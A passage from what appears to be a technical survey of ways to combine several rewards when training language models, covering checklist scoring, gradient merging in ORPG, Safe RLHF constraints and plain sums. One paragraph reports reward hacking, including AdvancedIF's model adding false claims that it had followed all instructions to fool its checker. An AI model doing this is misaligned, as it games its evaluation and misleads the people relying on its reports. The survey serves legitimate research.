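The AdvancedIF result is also less clear-cut than its averages suggest. Partial credit scored higher on conversations with several turns (64.4 per cent against 56.4) but lower on the other two categories. An equal mixture of the two rewards has a printed average of 55.7, but its three category scores average 52.8.

An all-or-nothing reward gives a sparser signal as the checklist grows. In *MDP-GRPO* (2026), the untrained model met every constraint less than 10 per cent of the time once a prompt had four. With five constraints, GRPO reached about 12 per cent and a stabilised version about 20 per cent. Developers still use all-or-nothing rewards. The training recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026) gives a positive reward only when an answer satisfies every item.

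ScopeIF's own method is a compromise that counts the items an answer meets, adds the average closeness of the failed items, and divides by the number of items. An answer that meets three of five items, with closeness scores of 0.9 and 0.5 on the other two, earns (3 + 0.7)/5 = 0.74, less than the 0.8 that any answer earns for meeting four. Near misses therefore increase the reward, but never by as much as meeting one more item would. This method raised the share of fully successful answers to 15.3 per cent for the 4B model and 19.6 per cent for the 8B model, while averaging the closeness scores gave 14.1 and 16.0 per cent.

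*Replay Failures as Successes* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) keeps the all-or-nothing reward but gives the model more successes to learn from. When an answer fails, the method removes the unmet requirements from the instruction and treats the answer as a success on the rest. The model trains on both the original and rewritten instructions. This helps early in training, when successes are rare, but a requirement that no answer meets is always removed from the rewritten instruction, so the model never gets a successful example of it. On ScopeIF's test, a 4B model trained this way met every requirement 6.7 per cent of the time. That comparison favours ScopeIF, whose model trained on the kind of instructions used in the test. On IFEval, a simpler public test, the two methods scored almost the same, at 87.2 and 88.2 per cent.

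No way of combining checklist items protects a requirement that isn't on the checklist. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), three AI judges rated answers without seeing the training checklist. Training improved the answers' completeness but lowered every other rating, including overall quality. The program that checked answers against the list also sometimes marked a two-part item as met when the answer satisfied only one part. AdvancedIF's model exploited its checker more directly, by adding claims that it had followed all the instructions.

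### Combining gradients instead of rewards

A gradient is the direction of change in a network's parameters that raises a reward fastest. *ORPG* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calculates a separate gradient for each of two rewards and combines them only at the end.

If the gradients conflict, the method removes the part of each that works against the other. When one reward has priority, the method changes only the other reward's gradient. For example, suppose the main reward's gradient is (4, 0) and the secondary one's is (−3, 1). Their plain sum is (1, 1), which loses three quarters of the progress on the main reward. Removing the opposing part turns the secondary gradient into (0, 1), and the combined step becomes (4, 1).

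If the gradients are compatible but one is much longer, the method brings their lengths closer together. With one setting, it moves a length ratio of 16 to 1 part of the way towards 4 to 1, and goes further the more closely the gradients' directions agree. In Fang and colleagues' tests, this adjustment contributed more than the handling of conflicts.

They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 three times with each method. Their method averaged 5.589 for usefulness and 6.904 for harmlessness, compared with 5.107 and 6.411 for GRPO. On mathematics, it had the highest average accuracy, 66.7 per cent, but its answers averaged 2,554 tokens, compared with 1,392 for the most concise method. It also needs a separate gradient calculation for each reward, and they tested it on only two rewards at a time. The method sets no minimum for either reward, so a model could still score very low on one.

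Constrained training does set a minimum. Safe RLHF, the 2023 method that Fang and colleagues follow in separating helpfulness from harmlessness, limits the average harm score with an adjustable multiplier. Because the limit is on the average across prompts, very safe answers to some prompts can offset harmful answers to others. A developer who wants every answer to be safe needs a stricter limit or a veto on individual answers.

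### When a plain sum does almost as well

Fang and colleagues' results also give some support to the ordinary sum. Separate normalisation scored 5.174 on usefulness and 6.435 on harmlessness, barely above GRPO's 5.107 and 6.411. The difference in harmlessness was smaller than the variation between runs. In Liu and colleagues' programming experiment with three rewards, models trained with the two methods passed almost the same share of tests on all four benchmarks, although separate normalisation led to fewer bugs and fewer overlong answers.

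*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found an average accuracy of 72.53 per cent with separate advantages and 72.06 per cent with a single merged reward on Qwen3-8B. Verma tried four versions of separate normalisation on the search agent, and none beat the gated sum. This is weak evidence, because one version crashed and another ran out of memory. Verma suspects that the method suits rewards that vary independently, whereas an agent that searches well also tends to ground its answers well.

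None of these comparisons includes a plain sum whose weights were thoroughly tuned. The clearest case where tuning was enough is still Smith and colleagues' small grid tasks, where they gave side effects a hundredfold weight.

Sometimes a developer can drop a reward. *DR Tulu* (2025), a model that writes research reports, had a separate reward for citations. Training split into two runs at step 650, one with that reward and one without. By step 1,300, the run without it had a slightly higher average score, 61.2 compared with 60.6. DR Tulu's format reward had reached its maximum early in training and contributed little after that.
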